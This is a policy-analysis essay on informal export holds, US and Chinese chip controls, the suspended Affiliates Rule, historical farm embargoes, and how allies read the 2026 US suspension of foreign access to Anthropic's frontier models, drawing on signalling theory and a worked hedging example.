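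Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November through the same programmes. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers the model to "vetted organizations" and does not mention an American-only condition. The restriction by nationality therefore appears to have eased, though Anthropic has not announced that it ended. American officials still have a part in the decisions that matter most. For example, a Danish grid operator that wants access with the fewest restrictions would have to pass a review that involves them.

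### Undecided chip licences

For chips, officials can get the same result by doing nothing. An application that nobody decides stops the sale as effectively as a refusal.

The backlog that began with BIS's hold in February had grown by the summer of 2025. Reuters reported on 1 August that thousands of applications were stalled, for China and for the rest of the world, and an American official told Reuters that it was the longest backlog in more than thirty years. Two years earlier, BIS had taken 38 days on average to decide an application and had refused only 2% of nearly 38,000.

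Nvidia's H20 was among the products awaiting a licence. More than two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales to China would resume, Reuters reported that BIS had still not issued one.

Reuters' sources blamed turmoil at BIS, which had lost experienced staff and restricted its communication with industry. The Commerce Department replied that BIS no longer rubber-stamped applications that raised serious security concerns. Both explanations could be true, and because BIS does not have to explain a delay, an exporter cannot tell which applies to its own case. It should wait if BIS is short of staff, but find another customer if officials have quietly decided against the sale.

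### China tells its companies not to buy

Buyers' governments use informal holds too. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, just as American officials were starting to review licences for it. On 12 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work. Reuters reported the same day that officials had asked Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest internet companies, why they needed the chip, but had not ordered them to stop buying it.

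China was stricter with the H200. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale, and Reuters reported that by the end of that month Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. On 14 January 2026, the day before BIS's new licensing rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Other officials had called in technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the measure was permanent.

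Two weeks later, during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, China approved a first batch of several hundred thousand H200s, Reuters reported. Few seem to have arrived by the summer. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the quarter after April were small, and would come to at most about 33,000 chips at the H200 price of about $27,000 that Reuters had reported. American licence conditions may explain part of the gap.

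China had good reasons to avoid a published ban. Its companies still needed Nvidia's chips for training, but its officials wanted them to buy more from domestic makers such as Huawei. With unpublished guidance, officials could let in some chips for some buyers and change the number whenever domestic supply or relations with Washington changed. Nvidia and the US government also had no official text to protest. This flexibility made planning harder for the companies, because a buyer that had placed an order in December could not know in January whether customs would let the chips through.

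### What officials gain, and who pays for it

The cases support the claim that requests are fast and adaptable. The White House limited the release of GPT-5.6 without settling whether using a hosted model is an export, and Lutnick's letter was legally weak on that question. China closed its border to the H200 and partly reopened it within two weeks. Requests also let governments back down without embarrassment, which may lead them to do so sooner. Washington could restore the British institute's access without publicly admitting that it had been wrong.

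For the same reason, nobody can hold officials to a standard. Developers cannot learn from the published order which abilities make a model a "covered frontier model". The British defence institute RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access out of open politics. Classifying the hacking test is defensible, since publishing it would help developers train models to score below the threshold and might teach attackers something. It is harder to see a security reason for keeping the framework's confidentiality rules or developers' duties from the companies that might have to follow them.

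Secrecy also makes favouritism difficult to rule out. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft framework, while smaller ones did not know what was in it. But there is little evidence that officials favoured anyone. They restricted both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct rivals, and many of the companies they left out had no model likely to need review. Customers have a stronger complaint, because when officials approve 20 companies for early access to a model, those companies get a head start over competitors that had no chance to apply.

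Holds also make companies more careful than the government may want them to be. A company that does not know where the limit is has reason to stay well inside it, especially after the June order. After Commerce dropped the licence requirement, Anthropic kept seeking the government's agreement to share Mythos 5 with foreign partners, and it then withheld Mythos 5.1 from foreign customers at release. Officials may have asked for this too, but if they did not, Anthropic chose the restriction itself.

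Chatham House objects that a restriction just before release does not slow the development of more powerful models, because the developer has already trained the model and can keep working on the next one. That objection applies to all these holds on models. Officials do gain a few weeks to test the model and repair their own systems. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how much they repair, and the government has published nothing about what it fixed during the 13 days it held back GPT-5.6.

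## Embargoes, and truces that suspend controls

The American embargo on Cuba is an extreme form of export control. BIS requires a licence to export almost anything there, including most ordinary goods that are not on its control list, and its general policy is to refuse most applications. An exporter in Miami would need a licence to send a desk to an office in Havana, and BIS would probably refuse it.

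An embargo can also cover one class of goods for every buyer in the world, as the American embargo on soybeans did in 1973. Whether an embargo targets a country or a class of goods, the buyer's conduct hardly matters. A Cuban office that wants a desk for an innocent use gets the same refusal as one that officials suspect of wrongdoing.

### Lists of countries and lists of names

China belongs to Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which had 24 members in November 2026, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An arms embargo covers weapons and is narrower than the embargo on Cuba, so an American company can still sell tractors in Shanghai.

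BIS's chip rules, including their presumption of denial, also rely on the list. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its decision prevails if BIS's table differs, as BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* explains. An arms embargo therefore also largely blocks a country's access to advanced chips.

BIS eased its review of H200 sales only for users in China and Macau. A university in Zimbabwe, another D:5 country, therefore still faces a presumption of denial for a chip that a cloud company in Shanghai has a fair chance of getting.

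The Entity List names companies, institutes and people that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from several departments adds a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Federal Register (2025), so a single department can keep a company on the list. BIS generally presumes it will deny licenses for sales to listed buyers, but BIS (2025) notes that exporters can always apply for one. The list does not restrict other buyers in the same country, including new companies set up by a listed one.

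### How close chip policy comes to an embargo on China

So far, US controls on selling Nvidia's best chips to China have had the same effect as an embargo, although Nvidia may still apply for a licence. BIS presumes denial for its Blackwell chips, and the Trump administration never agreed to Nvidia's requests to sell them in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026).

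The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Washington approved its sale to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 per H200, that is at most about 89,000 chips. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments but gave no reason.

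American policy explains only part of the shortage. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Chinese companies can also still rent some computing power abroad.

Together, these measures amount to an embargo on the best American chips and a quota on older ones. American officials could turn the quota into a full embargo by refusing every application, without changing the published rule. American sellers would bear part of the cost, and two farm embargoes from the 1970s and 1980s are the usual evidence of how large and lasting that cost can be.

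### Soybeans, 1973

In the year before June 1973, the price of soybeans in Chicago rose from about $3.50 a bushel to about $12. Peru's anchovy catch, a rival source of protein for animal feed, had collapsed, and the Soviet Union had bought heavily on world markets. On 27 June the Nixon administration stopped exports of soybeans and cottonseed to every country, including allies, to hold down food prices at home.

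The total ban lasted five days. The administration then issued licences that let exporters ship half the soybeans they still owed under existing contracts. It relaxed these limits over the summer and had dropped them by early October, as the new American harvest came in.

The shock was greatest in Japan, where people eat soybeans daily as tofu, miso and soy sauce and about nine-tenths of the supply came from the United States. Japan still imported about as many soybeans in 1973 as in 1972. But its government concluded it depended too much on one supplier, and from 1979 it helped finance a programme to turn the Cerrado, the savanna of central Brazil, into farmland. Brazil is now the world's largest soybean exporter.

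How much of that followed from the embargo is disputed. Akio Hosono and colleagues, in *Development for Sustainable Agriculture* (2016), treat the embargo as the event that turned Japan towards the Cerrado, and give the joint programme much of the credit for the farming that followed. The timing is evidence against the larger claim that the embargo created Brazil's soybean industry, because the harvest had already grown from about 1.5 million tonnes in 1970 to about 5 million in 1973, and farmers had gathered the 1973 crop before Nixon acted. High world prices and cheap government credit would have encouraged more planting anyway. The Japanese programme also covered only about 345,000 hectares, a small part of the land that Brazil later planted with soybeans, although it may have shown other farmers what the savanna could grow.

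American soybean exports also kept growing through the 1970s, and the United States had more customers at the end of the decade than at the start, though it lost market share. The embargo probably sped up that loss, which was already under way. This was a real drawback for a measure that did little to supply American consumers beyond one summer.

### Grain for the Soviet Union, 1980–81

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, President Carter announced that the United States would withhold 17 million tonnes of grain that the Soviet Union had ordered. He let another 8 million tonnes go ahead because a 1975 agreement guaranteed them. President Reagan, who had campaigned against the embargo, lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

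The Soviet Union wanted the grain mainly to feed livestock, and it bought most of it elsewhere. Argentina refused to join the embargo and signed a five-year supply agreement with Moscow in July 1980. Canada and Australia limited their sales at first but were soon selling more. By common estimates, the Soviet Union imported about 31 million tonnes in the year to June 1980, some 6 million less than planned, and about 34 million the following year. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Lessons of the Grain Embargo* (1980) that the policy had failed because the American government could not control where other countries' grain went.

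The US share of Soviet grain imports fell from about 70% before the embargo to about a quarter in the 1980–81 season. To protect farmers, the US government took over exporters' cancelled contracts and paid farmers to store grain, at a cost usually estimated at $2 billion to $3 billion.

Many farmers also blamed the embargo for the slump that ruined thousands of them later in the 1980s. A US Department of Agriculture study, *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986), attributed the slump mainly to a strong dollar, a world recession and price supports that kept American grain expensive. Total American grain exports had risen during the embargo, because buyers that Argentina no longer supplied turned to the United States.

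After a poor harvest, the Soviet Union bought about 22 million tonnes of American grain in the 1984–85 season, more than in any year before the embargo. But Soviet buyers now had other long-term suppliers and could choose when to buy American, so the United States had lost its place as their main supplier. Congress responded to the embargo in 1982 by barring presidents from cancelling farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except in a war or national emergency.

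A chip embargo should hurt the buyer more at first than a grain embargo, because many countries can grow wheat but no other company sells a chip as good as Nvidia's Blackwell. It also gives the buyer a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and customers who have paid for one may not return when prices fall.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS has suspended since November 2025, concerns companies that the Entity List does not name.

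Until September 2025, the restrictions on a listed company did not apply to a company it owned if that company was "legally distinct" from it. They covered the listed company's branch offices but not its separately registered subsidiaries. If BIS listed a chip designer in Shenzhen, the designer could register a new company in Hong Kong and place orders through it. BIS then had to find the new company and list it too, and the designer could register another. BIS described this pattern in the Federal Register as a reason to change the standard.

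The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, automatically extends the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50%. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long applied it to people and companies under sanctions. The rule also covers affiliates of listed military end users and of some sanctioned parties.

It matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because the chip rules already depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. It would mainly affect products such as measuring instruments, machine parts and software, which many Chinese-owned companies outside China can buy without a licence.

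#### Adding up 30% and 20%

Suppose two companies on the Entity List, Alpha and Beta, own 30% and 20% of Meridian, an invented electronics firm in Singapore. Neither controls Meridian, and investors whom BIS does not restrict own the other half. An American company wants to sell Meridian a laboratory instrument.

With the rule in force, the exporter adds the two stakes together, as National Law Review explains using the same percentages. They total exactly 50%, so the rule covers Meridian. Suppose exports to Beta need a licence for every item under BIS's jurisdiction and face a presumption of denial, while exports to Alpha need a licence only for items on the control list and get case-by-case review. Beta's terms are stricter, so they apply to Meridian even though Beta has the smaller stake.

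The restrictions also pass down the chain of ownership. If Meridian owns half of a factory in Penang, the factory is covered too, even though Alpha and Beta together have only a 25% economic interest in it.

If Beta had owned 19%, the total would be 49% and the rule would not apply. The exporter would still have reason for caution, because BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign. If the exporter knew that Beta owned part of Meridian but could not find out how much, a situation BIS calls Red Flag 29, it would have to determine the size of the stake, get a licence or find an exception before shipping. An exporter that miscalculates the total can be liable even if the mistake was honest.

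BIS suspended the rule after 42 days, so Meridian can now buy the instrument on the same terms as any other company in Singapore.

### The exchange at Busan

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced new export controls of its own. Xinhua's *Çin İhracat Kontrol Önlemlerini Askıya Aldı* (2025), a Turkish-language report by China's state news agency, lists six announcements covering five more rare earth elements (metals used in magnets, motors and electronics), rare earth processing equipment, lithium batteries, graphite for battery anodes and very hard industrial materials.

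The controls also applied outside China, to any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A German company selling a $10,000 motor that contained $10 of Chinese rare earths would have needed Beijing's permission. The United States has long claimed similar control over some foreign products with American content. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

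Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended its October controls, each for a year. China also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had imposed that ban in December 2024 in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors.

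The exchange left many controls in place on both sides. The Entity List still applied to every company named on it, and China kept its ban on selling these minerals to the American military. In *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), Squire Patton Boggs expected China to issue general licences for American buyers that would effectively remove some controls dating from 2023. A year later Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that general licensing requirements remained. American manufacturers had regained access to the minerals, but Chinese officials could still decide how quickly to process each application.

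### What a stay does in law

BIS paused the Affiliates Rule with a stay, an order that temporarily suspends a rule without cancelling it. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule's changes to the regulations on 10 November 2025 and scheduled their return, word for word, for 10 November 2026. The rule would therefore return automatically unless BIS published something new to extend the pause.

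During the pause, an exporter that sells to Meridian does not break the Affiliates Rule. This protects exporters more firmly than BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which stayed in the regulations.

The wording of the stay still caused confusion. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noticed that it refers to amendments numbered as high as 29, although the original rule had only 17, and that some passages suggest only part of the rule was on hold. But BIS also wrote that it was suspending "all changes" the rule had made, which is the better guide to what it meant. On that reading, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) seems wrong to say that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension, since the stay covers the part of the regulations that contains it. Exporters still have a general duty not to ignore signs that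 a buyer is a front for a listed company.

#### The extension

On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The announcement did not change the date in the regulations. National Law Review (2026) noted that the government had not explicitly confirmed that the extension would cover the Affiliates Rule. On 28 October, Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) warned that the rule was still due to return in 13 days.

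BIS published the extension on 9 November, the last day of the original pause. China announced a matching extension of its pause on the October controls the same day, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Accounts of the new deadline differ slightly. National Law Review gives 10 January as the date the rule takes effect, while Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) describes the suspension as running through that day. An exporter unsure whether the rule covers a shipment planned for that Sunday would be safer sending it earlier.

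### Why both sides prefer a date to a repeal

In 2025, BIS wrote that protecting national security required the Affiliates Rule or something stricter. Repealing the rule weeks later in exchange for minerals would have been hard to defend. With a pause, BIS could say that it was still evaluating the risk, and the administration could tell critics in Congress that it had made no permanent concession.

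If BIS had repealed the rule, it could still have reissued it without notice, but someone in Washington would have had to make that decision and take the blame for ending the truce. Because the suspension has an expiry date, the rule returns if the two governments fail to agree, without either having to take a hostile step. This makes the threat of its return more believable.

China gains in the same way. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's Commerce Ministry, said in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that the latest extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". China also keeps its best source of pressure. If Washington restores the Affiliates Rule, Beijing can let its controls return and describe that as the end of a concession.

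On 24 November China extended its pause on the older minerals ban to 27 January, 17 days after the rest of the truce expires. Whether or not it intended this, China will have time to see what the United States does before deciding on gallium.

The arrangement has drawbacks for both governments. If BIS was right about the loophole, listed companies will have had 14 months to set up new affiliates and buy through them. China's customers can use the time to stockpile minerals and look for other suppliers. The truce covers only the measures that each side agreed to pause, so it does not prevent new ones. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but it extended the minerals pause a week after the summit. On 25 November Washington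 announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, when they could agree on another extension.

### Preparing for a rule that may never apply

Before the Affiliates Rule, an exporter could check a customer's name against a published government list. If the rule returns, the list will be incomplete because it will not name the affiliates. The exporter will have to find out who owns each customer, and who owns the owners, in countries where companies may not have to disclose this.

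BIS estimated that suspending the rule would save exporters only 245 licence applications over the year, less than 1% of its normal annual number. Most of the burden comes from checking customers for sales that turn out to need no licence. An American instrument maker with 2,000 foreign customers, for example, would have to check them all to find the few half owned by listed companies.

BIS responds that exporters should already be investigating ownership to comply with the Treasury's 50% rule on sanctions. That is fair for banks and large manufacturers, which often pay specialist firms to do it. But the Treasury and BIS restrict different companies, so an exporter that has checked a customer's owners for sanctioned parties has to check them again against the Entity List. Smaller exporters may never have done either check.

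Some of the work can't wait for a decision in January. A company that signs a contract in December for delivery in February needs to know whether it can cancel if the customer becomes restricted in between. National Law Review advises exporters to add a right to cancel to their contracts and to require customers to report changes of ownership. It also reports a former BIS official's remark that major companies are already updating their contracts. Dechert suggests a "proportionate readiness plan", because a company could spend heavily on a rule that BIS suspends again.

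If a company prepares for suspended controls to return and the suspension is extended again, it has wasted part of its money, although the ownership records it collected will still help it comply with sanctions. A company that waits may have to stop shipments overnight if the controls return. The companies that waited in the autumn of 2026 guessed right, but they did not know it until the last day. The short extensions make the choice harder, because two months is barely long enough to survey a large customer base.

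This caution may help Washington by giving BIS part of the rule's effect during the truce. An exporter may drop a customer like Meridian because replacing it costs less than tracing its owners every few months. Customers that have done nothing wrong could be dropped along with those that have. BIS asked for comments on the rule in 2025 and received 29, but it has twice put off considering them, so exporters do not know whether the rule will return in the same form.

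## What a public suspension tells other governments

Foreign buyers of American technology have to guess whether Washington will cut them off, much as American exporters spent the autumn of 2026 guessing whether BIS would bring back the Affiliates Rule. Officials can promise not to cut buyers off, but a government planning a cutoff could make the same promise, so buyers learn more from what the government has done.

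Political scientists have developed theories about this kind of evidence, mostly to explain how states convince each other that they will fight or impose sanctions. The June 2026 order is hard to fit into these theories. Lutnick justified it by citing the danger of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia, but it also cut off America's allies.

### Costly signals

Threats are easy to make, so the other side may not believe them. A government can overcome this doubt with a costly signal, an act whose consequences it would not accept if it were bluffing.

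*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can send a signal. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a commitment that would be politically damaging to abandon. Sunk costs are lost whatever happens, whereas a commitment carries no penalty if nobody tests it. In Fearon's mathematical models, leaders who send either kind of signal never give way when an opponent challenges them. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

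*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds costs that a government will have to keep paying, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country, and costs that it pays up front but can recover by following through. In Quek's experiments on all four kinds of cost, a low cost made a signal more convincing than a free one only if the sender could recover it by following through. The other three kinds persuaded people only when the cost was high.

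An export suspension costs the country that imposes it some sales every day, but the government may bear little of that loss. After President Carter withheld grain from the Soviet Union in 1980, the US government took over exporters' cancelled contracts, so it clearly paid for its own policy. Anthropic bore most of the immediate cost of the June order, and the administration had been fighting the company for months. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that the administration gave up much by issuing the order, and so see it as weaker evidence of resolve.

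#### Do leaders pay for backing down?

Much of the research on tied hands concerns audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a foreign threat and then backing down. Fearon argued in 1994 that these costs help democracies in a crisis. Voters can remove a leader who is caught bluffing, so opponents have reason to take the leader's threats seriously.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs, the domestic political penalty for backing down from a public threat. They found hardly any evidence of them in international crises since 1945, including Suez and the Iran hostage crisis. They think leaders usually avoid clearly committing themselves because they want room to change course. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether the leader is consistent, and those who care about national honour do so whether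 or not the leader made a threat. Authoritarian governments also don't perceive democracies' threats in the way audience cost theory requires.

Audience costs might matter and still be hard to observe. A leader who expects to be punished heavily for an empty threat will not make one, so historians would see few leaders being punished. Snyder and Borghard tried to avoid this problem by examining how leaders made decisions during each crisis. That is a sensible test, although it depends on a good record of what the leaders were thinking.

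Lutnick's letters to Anthropic let him end the licence requirement or bring it back as he saw fit, which is the flexibility Snyder and Borghard would expect. He withdrew the order without any obvious political damage. Foreign buyers would be unwise to treat any of the letters as a commitment.

### Pressure that stays private

Most successful pressure may never become public. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) argues that sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather give in than suffer them has reason to do so before they begin. The sanctions that governments impose are therefore disproportionately the ones that were going to fail.

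This would explain why sanctions look so ineffective. In a widely used set of 116 cases from 1900 to 1990, sanctions succeeded 34% of the time, though one critic's reassessment puts the rate at 5%. But only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage, before sanctions were imposed. Security disputes leave few public records of threats that worked, so Drezner turned to cases in which the United States threatened sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or the environment. Many ended before any sanctions began, and these produced significantly larger concessions than those in which sanctions went ahead.

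Disputes over fishing nets may not be a good guide to disputes over security. Drezner replies that governments usually ask for only modest changes in security cases too, and that statistical studies have not found that threatening military force makes sanctions more successful. The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish how often secret threats over security succeed.

In Kurizaki's (2007) model, from *Efficient Secrecy*, a public threat is more believable than a private one but harder to obey, because a government that gives in to it has to face its own voters. These effects can balance, so that a private threat is as compelling as a fully credible public one.

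In June, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 when White House officials asked, and no order followed. Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 the same month and received a public order. A foreign government that counts only public orders will miss the requests that companies accepted and underestimate how often Washington restricts supply.

### Control of a hub

The United States could cut off so many people in one evening because a few American companies provide the most capable hosted models. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines this kind of power in banking and on the internet. Economic networks tend to develop hubs that most traffic passes through. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

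To use a hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could both watch other countries and cut them off in financial messaging, the system that banks use to arrange transfers, provided that its allies agreed. On the internet it could only watch, because it had no institution able to make American internet companies cut other countries off. The June letter did something close to that for AI. Its legal basis was weak, but Anthropic obeyed it within hours.

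Farrell and Newman expect other states to respond by leaving the network, building alternatives or finding hubs of their own to exploit. A state will stay as long as it gains more than it loses, which can be a long time. They point to China, which seems to have reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE.

They think allies matter more than rivals here. European countries rely on American networks more heavily than China or Russia does, but they are more likely to control important parts of these networks or be able to build their own. If they decided Washington was abusing its position, they could do it more damage than China or Russia could.

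### When the stated target is a rival

Most of these theories describe a government pressuring the state it wants to influence. In June, the stated concern was Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports much the same motive. But a user in Lyon lost access to Fable 5 just as a user in Shanghai would have.

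Drezner defines economic coercion as a threat to disrupt trade unless the target meets a stated demand. By that definition the order coerced Anthropic, because officials had told the company to fix or withdraw its model. It did not coerce France or Britain, because nobody had demanded anything of them, so their governments could not end the order by giving in. They also had not received the private warning that Kurizaki's argument requires.

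On Fearon's account, China should have learned something about American resolve from the order, to the extent that issuing it hurt the administration. Allies could instead conclude that Washington would accept harm to them as a side effect. Farrell and Newman would expect them to reconsider how much they depend on American suppliers.

The suspension also directly harmed security. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Financial Times that allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at the time, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that about 200 institutions in 15 countries had been testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

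### An invented example: when to pay for a second supplier

Hedging means paying for an alternative supplier in case access to the current one is cut off. Suppose a European company runs its business on a foreign AI model and does not know which of two kinds of government controls its access. One kind has a 50% chance of cutting off access in any year, and the other has a 1% chance. The company thinks there is a 2% chance that it faces the first kind. These numbers are invented.

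The yearly risk of a cutoff is the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each kind of government is:

0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0198, or about 2%

A cutoff would cost the company 10 million euros, and a standby supplier costs 0.5 million a year. The standby supplier is worth the money only if the yearly risk of a cutoff is above 5%. At 2%, the expected loss is 0.2 million a year, so the company does not hire one.

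Then the government suspends access. The ready kind of government accounts for 0.0100 of the 0.0198 chance of this happening, so the company now thinks there is a 0.0100 / 0.0198, or about 50.5%, chance that it faces the ready kind. The new yearly risk is:

0.505 × 0.50 + 0.495 × 0.01 = 0.257, or about 26%

One suspension has raised the estimated risk of another thirteenfold, because a government that is ready to suspend exports is 50 times as likely to do so as one that is not. The company's expected loss is now about 2.6 million a year, so it should pay for the standby supplier.

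Suppose that access returns and nothing happens for a year. The ready kind of government has a 50% chance of getting through a year without a cutoff, and the other kind has a 99% chance. A quiet year is therefore some evidence that the government is the restrained kind. The company updates its estimate in the same way each year:

| | Chance that the government is the ready kind | Risk of a cutoff in the next year | Expected yearly loss (million euros) |
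|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suspension | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Just after it | 50.5% | 25.7% | 2.57 |
| After one quiet year | 34.0% | 17.7% | 1.77 |
| After two | 20.7% | 11.1% | 1.11 |
| After three | 11.6% | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| After four | 6.2% | 4.1% | 0.41 |

The risk falls below 5% after four years without another suspension, so the company pays the standby supplier for four years, or 2 million in total, because of a suspension that might have lasted a few weeks. If the government cut off access again soon after the first suspension, the risk would rise to about 49% and take ten years without another suspension to fall below 5%.

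#### What the example leaves out

The result depends heavily on how likely the company first thought it was that the government was the kind ready to suspend exports. If it had put that chance at 0.1%, one suspension would raise the yearly risk only to about 3.3%, and hedging would still cost more than it could be expected to save. A buyer in a country that has trusted the United States for decades might start with an estimate that low.

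The example also ignores the reason for the suspension. If a model had helped someone shut down a power grid, even a restrained government would probably suspend access, so the company would learn little about the government from the suspension. A suspension over a weakness the developer considered minor would give the company more reason to worry about future suspensions. The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak matters to foreign buyers partly because it bears on whether the order was an unusual response to an unusual danger.

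The standby supplier may not be safe either. After June, a buyer could have seen the order as the result of a feud with Anthropic. President Trump called the company "woke" and "radical left" in a social media post, The National reported, and the order did not cover comparable OpenAI models. Sacks denied that earlier disputes had influenced it. If the feud was the cause, a contract with OpenAI would have been a good hedge. But two weeks later the White House held back GPT-5.6, which suggests that a buyer worried about American cutoffs needs a supplier outside the United States, or model weights on its own machines. The example assumes that the standby prevents the whole loss, but either of these options may be less capable than the model it replaces.

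An election could make four years without another suspension almost irrelevant to a company's estimate of the risk, or lead the company to relax sooner. Other buyers' decisions also matter. When many companies buy from alternative suppliers, those suppliers can improve their products and lower their prices, which gives more companies a reason to hedge.

### How allies reacted

The European Commission responded cautiously at first. It said it was assessing what the order meant for EU citizens, and that the models had benefits for cyber defence but also raised serious security concerns, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times. The report also said the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. Reuters wrote a few days later that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos. Both could be true if the Commission had access only to Fable 5.

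Five days after the order, the Commission was less cautious. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* reports its position that the United States could act against serious risks but should not discriminate against trusted partners. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technology sovereignty, challenged anyone to name a partner that deserved more trust than Europe and called the episode further proof that the EU had to strengthen its own technology. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the "kill switch" had shown that this goal was never abstract.

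The timing was embarrassing for Europeans who favoured close ties with Washington. Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals.

The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked again at the G7 summit. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026).

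The official had a point, because exempting all British users would have let through anyone who could borrow a British account. But Lutnick could have exempted vetted organisations, as he did ten days later. He lifted the order for everyone soon afterwards, so Washington never exempted an allied country and never publicly reversed its refusal.

At home, British ministers avoided criticising Washington. Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether depending on American companies in health, education and security endangered the country. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not directly address the danger but spoke of building British strengths that other countries would need, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

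#### The French council's note

The fullest official analysis is *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. The Council defines a kill switch as the immediate remote suspension of a digital service, and treats the June order as the first time this threat became real for frontier models. It also cites earlier, smaller cases. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and US sanctions have cut off Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, from American digital services.

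The Council does not expect Washington to cut Europe off from ordinary office software or cloud storage on a large scale or for long. It still advises every organisation that buys AI to keep an up-to-date assessment of the risk.

It also interprets the order as an extension of the chip controls on China, meant partly to prevent distillation by Chinese laboratories. On this reading, Europeans suffered because of a US contest with China. Distillation may have worried some officials, but Lutnick did not mention it in the public parts of his letter, and Anthropic had already designed Fable 5 to limit itself when a user appeared to be attempting it.

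The Council is more convincing on what would protect Europe. Building data centres in France does not help if they run American models, because the provider can still switch the models off. The Council wants European governments to reserve part of their public computing power for developing frontier models, favour European suppliers in public contracts, and recruit the foreign engineers whom the order had locked out of their own company's models. It admits that Europe has at times been too slow to reduce its dependence.

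### The "trusted partners" proposal at Evian

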